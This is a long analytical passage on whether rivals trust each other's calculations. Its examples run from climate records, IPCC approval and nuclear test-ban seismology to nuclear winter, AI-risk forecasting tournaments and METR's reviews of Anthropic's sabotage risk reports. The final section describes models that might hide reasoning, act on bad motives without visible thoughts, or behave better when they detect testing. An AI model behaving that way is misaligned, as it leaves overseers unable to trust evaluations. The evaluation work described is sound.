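A dispute over how much the land has already warmed is a more direct test of persuasion. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the existing temperature records. He worried that their compilers had selected stations badly, that growing cities had heated nearby thermometers, and that adjustments to the data had introduced bias. In 2010 he started a project called Berkeley Earth to rebuild the record. Its funders included a foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch, who had also paid for groups that disputed climate science.

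Muller's team used about 39,000 stations, over five times as many as the main existing collection had, and developed its own statistical method. In October 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, which closely matched the records Muller had doubted. The following July, Muller wrote in The New York Times that he was a converted skeptic and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

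Anthony Watts, who ran a popular skeptical blog, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out, he rejected them. He complained that the team had publicized its papers before peer review, and that it had analyzed 60 years of data when his own study of badly sited weather stations covered only 30. The second complaint had some merit, because there was little information about the stations' condition in earlier decades. The papers later passed peer review, but Watts did not change his mind.

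Muller had stated his objections in advance and then designed calculations to test them. He knew how his team had handled the data, so he could not easily suspect a trick. Watts had promised to accept the result without settling which years the team should analyze or when it should publish, so he could object to the method after seeing the answer. Watts had also built a large audience that distrusted the temperature record, while Muller had mostly criticized the quality of the evidence. Two people are far too few to show which difference mattered most.

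Muller's experience supports Tegmark's idea that rivals should do the calculation themselves, but Muller could not pass on his confidence to the skeptics who had been on his side. A government's own analysts might likewise become convinced that AI is dangerous and still fail to convince the officials they work for.

### Approval line by line

The IPCC deals with this problem by involving the officials. Scientists write the long chapters of its assessments, and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from member governments then meet and must reach consensus on every sentence of a short summary for policymakers. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

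In 2021, the IPCC listed corrections it had made to match the main text to the approved summary, and one of them shows how approval affected the reporting of a number. The original passage gave the best estimate and both ranges for climate sensitivity, and added that sensitivity was "virtually certain" to be above 1.5 °C. The replacement keeps the best estimate and ranges. It is more careful in that it attaches high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range and only medium confidence to the upper end, but it is less informative because it omits the statement about 1.5 °C.

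A government that has approved a summary cannot easily claim that foreign scientists imposed the findings on it, but it can still distance itself from them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5 °C, and the United States declared that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

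Approval also gives every government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary. Some governments feared the charts would affect how treaty negotiators divided the burden. The data stayed in the underlying report, which fewer politicians read. Governments have found it easier to approve an estimate of how the planet behaves than a finding about who should act. International scientific panels on AI may well meet the same resistance.

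### The American disputes of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, five researchers known for criticizing mainstream assessments. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen them. On the day the review came out, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for many American limits on emissions.

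The five accepted the IPCC's upper figure of 4 °C for the likely range of climate sensitivity, but argued that the lower figure should be about 1.8 °C instead of 2.5 °C. This would once have been a minor dispute, since Charney's range started at 1.5 °C. It still has large practical consequences. If S is the sensitivity, and carbon dioxide rises from its preindustrial level of about 280 parts per million to a new level C, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is roughly

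ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

If climate sensitivity is 3 °C, warming reaches 2 °C when carbon dioxide is at about 444 parts per million, not far above the present level of roughly 430. If sensitivity is 1.8 °C, warming does not reach 2 °C until about 605 parts per million. Two governments whose estimates of sensitivity differ by less than a factor of two could therefore disagree about whether the matter is urgent.

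The National Academies, which had convened Charney's panel 46 years earlier, responded in September 2025 with a review they initiated and funded themselves. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. More than 85 climate scientists published a separate critique of the Energy Department's report, and the department disbanded its five-member group. The Environmental Protection Agency still revoked the finding in February 2026. It argued mainly that it lacked the legal power to regulate greenhouse gases on that basis.

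In January 2026 President Donald Trump had also announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organizations. The order's stated reason was that membership was contrary to American interests. Trump did not offer a different estimate of climate sensitivity in it, so a more precise estimate would not have addressed his objection. By leaving, the United States also gives up its role in approving future IPCC summaries, and later administrations will find it easier to say they never agreed to those summaries.

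## Do rival states believe each other's calculations? Test monitoring and nuclear winter

Climate scientists publish most of their data, so a government that doubts their findings can check them. The United States and the Soviet Union shared far less about nuclear weapons. But between 1958 and 1990 their scientists worked on several of the same technical questions, sometimes together, and each government had to decide whether to believe the other's answers.

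### The Geneva experts

In early 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted scientists to design a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a treaty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed in May to technical talks. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of efforts to police a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that the Soviets expected the talks to be a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

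Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed that explosions in the air or the sea would be easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so it can be detected only from seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one underground nuclear test, an American one called Rainier. Its yield, the energy it released, was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

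They relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first falls at some stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviets had proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

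Both sides accepted a version of Penney's plan. They recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. They called such a system "workable and effective" in their own report.

The experts did agree, but they hid one important difference by stating a range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their estimate that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, 20 was the Soviet estimate and 100 was the American one. The experts also did not settle what would happen after a suspicious event. The West wanted an automatic inspection, but the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

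### The same records, two answers

The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests, several of them underground. In January an American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, judging by the new data, the Geneva network could identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test.

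The Americans had a good reason to revise their figures. James Fisk, who had led their delegation in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But the Soviets had not made the measurements, and the revision undermined a treaty they wanted. They refused for months to consider the data, saying that the Americans had used seismographs other than those specified in Geneva.

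A second American finding made matters worse. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb's seismic signal by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. If the cavity is large enough, the blast is too weak to crush the rock when it reaches the walls, so the rock springs back and transmits much less energy. Latter thought this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion, about 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, look like a one-kiloton explosion. A US government panel soon put the likely reduction at only about tenfold. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the theory, though with a factor below 300.

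Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva in November and December 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs their argument from the verbatim records. The Soviets excluded readings that seemed too low from two Californian stations, and all readings taken 1,100 to 2,500 kilometers from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading. Each side then fitted a formula to the data, relating the seismic magnitude (M) to the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons (Y).

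| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes per year larger than a one-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 7,400, later 3,000 |

The formulas almost agree at 20 kilotons but differ by 0.55 magnitude units at one kiloton. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so this difference means about three and a half times as many earthquakes to rule out. That accounts for nearly all of the gap between 25,000 and 7,400. Different choices about which readings to trust had led to a disagreement about whether anyone could police a ban.

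Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Hans Bethe supported a ban and Latter opposed one, but they presented the cavity theory together. Bethe was arguing against his own political interest, which should have made him more believable. The Soviets eventually conceded that the theory was valid, but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. They also took offense at the implication that they might cheat on a massive scale.

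Dishonesty does not seem to explain the split. Barth found no instructions telling the Americans to emphasize disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviets doubted their own arguments. Competent people on both sides had the same seismograms, and each side found defensible reasons for the answer its government preferred. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that separate analysis will lead rivals to agree.

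The Soviets turned out to be closer to the truth on the number of earthquakes. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the figure was about zero.

The Soviets were right partly by luck. The network that the experts agreed on in 1958 would have worked, but both delegations had relied on the wrong method, which was to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moves. Background noise often hides that direction, so the method proved very unreliable. The method that worked compares different kinds of seismic wave. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. Seismologists developed this test too late to help the negotiators.

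### Arguing over inspections

In February 1960 the United States proposed a nuclear test ban that would exempt underground explosions below magnitude 4.75. The next month the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, as long as both sides also stopped smaller tests for the time being. The remaining dispute was mostly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained events. The Americans wanted about 20 inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three.

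Better data narrowed this gap. In 1962 the Americans found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 they had estimated. They then expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above that magnitude and reduced their demand to eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

Seismology could not resolve the remaining difference. Suppose there are 12 unidentified events in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Eight inspections would give them a 67% chance of visiting the right site, and three would give them a 25% chance. Both governments could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether a 25% chance of exposure would deter cheating, and about how much the inspectors might spy on the way.

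An American test in December 1961 had also shaken confidence in the method. Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexican salt, produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton explosion in the softer rock of Nevada. Seismologists estimated Gnome's depth at about 130 kilometers, but it was about 350 meters. Gnome would have counted as an earthquake under the inspection rules the Soviets had proposed.

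In July 1963 the negotiators tried one last time for a complete ban, then gave up and reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which avoided the disputed calculation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those from outside the other's territory, and Richards and Zavales point out that the treaty does not mention verification.

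Disagreement about seismology was not the only obstacle to a full ban. Richards and Zavales judge that too few US senators would have voted for one even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections. Underground testing continued for the next three decades, averaging about one explosion a week.

### Rock and yield

In March 1960 Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, in Central Asia. The Soviets reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter said he personally did not accept this because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Richards and Zavales consider the report entirely plausible. It was an early hint that explosions of the same size produce stronger seismic waves in some places than in others, and this difference became the center of a dispute in the 1970s and 1980s.

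In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, but from 1976 both governments said they were complying. To check Soviet compliance, the Americans had to estimate the yields of explosions from thousands of kilometers away.

They did this in two steps. They first calculated a magnitude from P waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's interior:

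m = log(A / T) + C

Here A is the largest height of the wave in its first few seconds, T is the time that one cycle takes, and C corrects for the distance to the station. Averaging the results from many stations gives the explosion's magnitude. The second step converts magnitude into yield, with a formula based on explosions whose yields are already known. Richards and Zavales give formulas that researchers later published for the main test sites:

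Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.69, a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, a yield of about 160 kilotons. A yield of 490 kilotons looks like a flagrant violation, but 160 kilotons is within the measurement error of a legal test.

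The difference comes from the rock under the two test sites. Nevada is geologically active, and the hot rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is older and colder, so the waves lose less energy on the way out.

American officials had evidence of this effect before they signed the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb, Longshot, on an Alaskan island. The formula used for Nevada tests put its yield at 300 kilotons.

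Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, describe a check that avoids most of the problem. Waves that travel along the Earth's surface are barely affected by the hot rock deep below Nevada, so they can give a second estimate of yield. For 33 Soviet tests, P waves interpreted with the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times the yields from surface waves. To make the two methods agree, an analyst has to subtract about 0.45 from the P-wave magnitude of a test at Semipalatinsk. The delays of P waves passing through the rock indicated the same correction.

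In 1977 the US government adopted a correction, which Evernden and Marsh report was only 0.2. The table applies different corrections to the Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, using Nevada's formula.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2, the government's choice in 1977 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.45, from surface waves and P-wave delays | 140 kilotons |

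van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the low correction as a deliberately cautious choice by an Air Force scientific panel, which wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. A government that fears a hidden violation may prefer to err in that direction. The price was that legal tests near the limit tended to look illegal. From 1981 the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the accusations put the largest Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that all seven of the largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were close to 150.

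The evidence did not completely clear the Soviets. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average yield of about 175 kilotons for five large explosions. They thought the rock at the site or small errors in the formula could explain the excess, and that it did not necessarily mean cheating.

### Uncertainty as an accusation

The two governments also disagreed about what the uncertainty meant. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if the Soviets exploded a 150-kiloton bomb, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300, as though the Soviets could exploit the whole range.

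They could not have relied on doing so. If the correction for geology is accurate and the errors are purely random, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five of appearing legal, but the chance that five such tests all appear legal is less than one in 2,000. About half of tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit will appear illegal even though they are legal.

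Random error shrinks when analysts average several kinds of wave, but a wrong correction for geology shifts every estimate in the same direction. Analysts can fix the correction by calibrating the site with an explosion of known yield. By the two published formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. Even one reliable Soviet yield near the limit would have shown that the American correction was much too small.

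The treaty required each side to supply such data, including the yields of two tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some senators would not ratify it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, and their refusal held back the data that might have reassured them. AI companies could have the same problem if they agreed to share safety records only after signing a treaty that depended on those records.

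### Measuring on each other's territory

On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It provided for three American seismic stations near Semipalatinsk and Soviet stations in the United States in return, according to *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko. By July, American scientists had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported.

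The Reagan administration was much less enthusiastic. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, which the Soviets seemed willing to accept. Van der Vink and Paine report that the White House rejected the proposal while criticizing seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory.

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. American officials claimed the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

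When CORRTEX measures a test of about 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one meter changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate. But CORRTEX had a political advantage, because it let each government collect its own evidence next to the other's bomb.

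The American and Soviet governments tried measuring nuclear tests together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They exploded one bomb in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk on September 14. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how teams from both countries brought their own equipment to each test. This let them measure the same explosion at the same time, which the scientists arguing over Hardtack II had never been able to do.

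Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a yield of 140 from distant Soviet seismographs, the kind of instrument American officials had dismissed. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and they were probably right, since both results are consistent with a yield below 150 once measurement error is considered. But under the standard they had applied to Soviet tests, the Nevada test could have been called a likely violation.

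On the day of the second test, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). The negotiators then agreed on detailed rules for verification. In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the United States no longer alleged "likely" violations, saying only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, and it came into force later that year.

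The measurements deserve only part of the credit. Seismologists had identified the main error in the 1970s, so the experiment mostly gave governments a way to accept what specialists already knew. The Cold War was also ending. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute had always been largely political, because the officials who judged whether a treaty was verifiable also wanted to keep testing. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that opponents of a complete ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. CORRTEX is useless for finding secret tests, so the time negotiators spent on it would delay a complete ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the organization that had set up the stations near Semipalatinsk, but the official's account supports his interpretation.

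Still, the experiment let Soviet and American scientists measure the yield of each other's explosions themselves instead of trusting the other side's figures, which 30 years of competing formulas had not made possible. The closest equivalent for AI would be for each company's evaluators to run their own tests on the other company's model, with enough access to confirm which model they were testing.

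The evidence was still not public after the measurements. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests, but van der Vink and Paine report that the American government refused to release the figures, even though it had Soviet permission. A government could therefore satisfy itself about its rival while outside scientists still argued from incomplete data.

### Nuclear winter in two countries

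At the height of the dispute over yields, American and Soviet scientists agreed about a far more frightening result. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on the climate after a nuclear war. They calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block most sunlight for weeks. After a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures in continental interiors could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. People called the effect "nuclear winter", and the paper TTAPS, after its authors' initials.

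Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reached a similar conclusion. A Russian journal received their paper, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov (1984), *Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны*, on September 21, 1983, three months before TTAPS appeared. Their work was not an independent discovery, however, because Aleksandrov and Western scientists had discussed and settled on a common scenario earlier that year for how much smoke the fires would produce, how high it would rise and how large its particles would be.

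Aleksandrov and Stenchikov made an important addition by modeling the whole globe in three dimensions, although very coarsely, with only two layers of atmosphere. The TTAPS model had followed a single vertical column of air, without winds or oceans. The Soviet model was derived from an American climate model, and they ran it on a much slower computer than their American colleagues had. Their calculation was therefore a partial check on how the atmosphere would respond to smoke, but not on the amount of smoke, which they had not estimated themselves.

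That omission matters because the result is extremely sensitive to the smoke. If the sun is directly overhead and scattering is ignored, the share of sunlight that gets through an absorbing layer is

I / I₀ = e^(−τ)

The optical depth is proportional to the amount of soot overhead. At an optical depth of 4, about 2% of the sunlight reaches the ground. With a quarter as much soot, the optical depth is 1 and about 37% gets through. If both teams had assumed four times too much soot, both would have wrongly predicted near darkness.

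A separate Soviet group, under the physicist Georgy Golitsyn, looked for natural analogues of the smoke, as Ginzburg describes in *The “nuclear winter” theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn*. Dust storms on Mars, for example, warm the upper atmosphere while cooling the surface. These observations were better evidence for the basic mechanism than results from a borrowed model, but they could not be used to estimate how much soot a burning city would release.

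### Who could use the result

The agreement was useful to people with different aims. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a skeptical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, recounts how Sagan used the finding to argue for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level at which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely. Supporters of disarmament could cite Soviet scientists to confirm the danger, while the Soviet government, which was campaigning against new American missiles, could quote famous American scientists. The US Defense Department accepted in 1985 that the effect was possible, but argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defense.

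American officials treated the Soviet calculation as evidence about Soviet motives rather than as a reason to believe the American one, though the agreement between the two could have persuaded both governments. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a US intelligence assessment, examined what Soviet leaders thought of the hypothesis and how far they were using it for propaganda, but did not judge whether it was correct. Other government analysts complained that Soviet scientists had taken their ideas, data and models from the West, so their results confirmed nothing. The complaint was largely right about the smoke but unfair to the three-dimensional modeling.

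By 1986, American researchers using more realistic three-dimensional models had found considerably milder cooling than earlier estimates, partly because the oceans would supply heat and rain would wash out some of the smoke. Some of them compared the result to autumn instead of winter. Analysts in Washington noted that most Soviet publications continued to ignore these lower estimates.

A larger international study shifted the emphasis from temperature to food. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a non-governmental body, brought together about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including both superpowers. They concluded in 1985 that even moderate cooling could ruin harvests, and that more people might die from hunger than from the explosions. This finding was more robust than the original headline figures because it depended less on exactly how cold it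 became, though it still depended on a substantial amount of smoke staying in the air.

Stenchikov later moved to the United States and worked with the American climate scientists Alan Robock and Luke Oman. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, used a far better model and found that the smoke would last longer than the studies of the 1980s had assumed. With 150 million metric tons of smoke, the world would cool by 7 to 8 °C for several years and still be about 4 °C colder after a decade. But they chose how much smoke to put into the model, so their results apply only if a war would put that much smoke into the upper atmosphere.

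### The soot dispute

In 2018, Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos questioned that condition by studying a war between India and Pakistan in which each side explodes 50 bombs of 15 kilotons. Robock's group had assumed that such a war would send five million metric tons of soot high into the atmosphere. When Reisner's group put the same amount into their own climate model, they got similar cooling. They then simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tons of soot. The vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where rain would soon remove it, so the effect on the climate was much smaller.

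The two groups agreed closely about the climate but disagreed about the fires. Anyone who compared only their climate models would have thought the question was settled. Robock and his colleagues replied that Los Alamos had simulated a suburban area, which had too little to burn to represent the dense cities of South Asia. The Los Alamos scientists answered that adding fuel did not necessarily produce a fire intense enough to lift the soot. A team at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel burned in each square meter.

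Some critics distrust the more reassuring answer because it came from a weapons laboratory, and others distrust scientists who have campaigned for disarmament, but neither suspicion helps determine how much soot would rise. Researchers can't burn a modern city to calibrate a model, whereas the American and Soviet governments could settle the comparable question about the rock at Semipalatinsk by exploding a bomb there and measuring the explosion together.

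Observations can still test individual steps in the calculations. In 2017 smoke from wildfires in western Canada rose from about 12 to 23 kilometers over two months because sunlight heated the soot in it. This supports the view of Robock's group that soot reaching the lower stratosphere will be heated by sunlight and rise further. It does not settle the main point in dispute, which is how much soot from a burning city would reach the lower stratosphere.

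Governments have asked for new reviews. The National Academies published one in 2025 at the request of Congress. It identified major uncertainties at every stage, from the choice of targets and the fuel in cities to the effects on food supplies. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war, with a final report due in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating the panel.

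## Do AI experts and evaluators reach the same answer?

The two sides of the soot dispute at least know which step of the calculation they disagree about. Researchers have looked for the equivalent step in AI risk by having people with opposite views argue for weeks or months.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit, ran the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions about politics and economics, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast alone, then defended their forecasts in teams. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups also disagreed about disasters that most people would survive. The median estimate for a catastrophe in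 which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity was 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters.

In spring 2023 FRI tried a smaller and more intensive version, which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

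Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side had engaged with the other's arguments at length. They also agreed on a surprising amount. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in the great majority of economically important fields by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, with the skeptics expecting slower change and more opportunity for people to respond. Agreement about the long run doesn't help negotiators much, because they have to decide what to do in the next few years.

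Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for discoveries before 2030 that would change people's minds. The most useful question for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would resolve only a small part of the disagreement between the groups.

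Suppose, hypothetically, that a worried developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and would move to 25% if evaluators reached that conclusion, or to 14% if they did not. A skeptical competitor starts at 0.1% and would move to 1% or 0.05%. Whatever the evaluators found, the two would still be at least 13 points apart. They would, however, have learned how the other interprets the evidence, because each would have said in advance how the result would change their estimate.

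In September 2025, FRI scored some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had little relation to how likely they thought extinction was, so a government could not have used these scores to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe. FRI now regularly questions several hundred experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will produce many more forecasts to score.

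The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. But two rivals who chose different wordings could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a disagreement about the risk.

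### Same data, different answers

Teams can reach different conclusions even when they share a question and all the evidence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of soccer players and referees and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.

The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. The results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible choices about which statistical model to use and which other facts, such as a player's position, to take into account. They commented on one another's methods before finishing, but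 their results did not converge. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the spread.

If someone had hired two of these teams at random, the pair would have disagreed about whether the effect was significant 44% of the time. In 47% of cases both would have found a significant effect, and in 9% neither would have. In that last case, the client would have had two matching reports that most of the other teams contradicted. Two rivals comparing one estimate each would face the same danger, with much worse data.

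### What METR checked

METR has agreed with Anthropic much more often than forecasters have agreed with each other, but it was judging arguments that Anthropic had already written. It endorsed the company's overall conclusions about catastrophic risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026.

The first of these was a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's evaluators describe their checks in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They read the unredacted report and a critique of it by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, saw sample data from the company's alignment tests, and interviewed key employees. They also gave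 Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions they expected to rely on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR then graded each claim on its evidence and reasoning. It agreed that none of the report's nine routes to catastrophe contributed much risk. It mostly agreed that the model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but noted that a model might act on bad motives by something like instinct, without writing down any incriminating thoughts. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its verdict.

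An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. A review should lead to fixes, but this also means that each side had influenced the other's text before they announced that they agreed.

It isn't clear exactly what METR and Anthropic agreed on. METR calls the risk "low" in its summary but accepts Anthropic's "very low" in its detailed assessment. The difference seemed trivial in 2025, but by August 2026 Anthropic was treating a move from "very low" to "low" as an increase in risk.

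In the March 2026 review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. The model might have behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before automating it completely. METR still considered the argument inadequate in a second review, which took account of Anthropic's planned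 changes.

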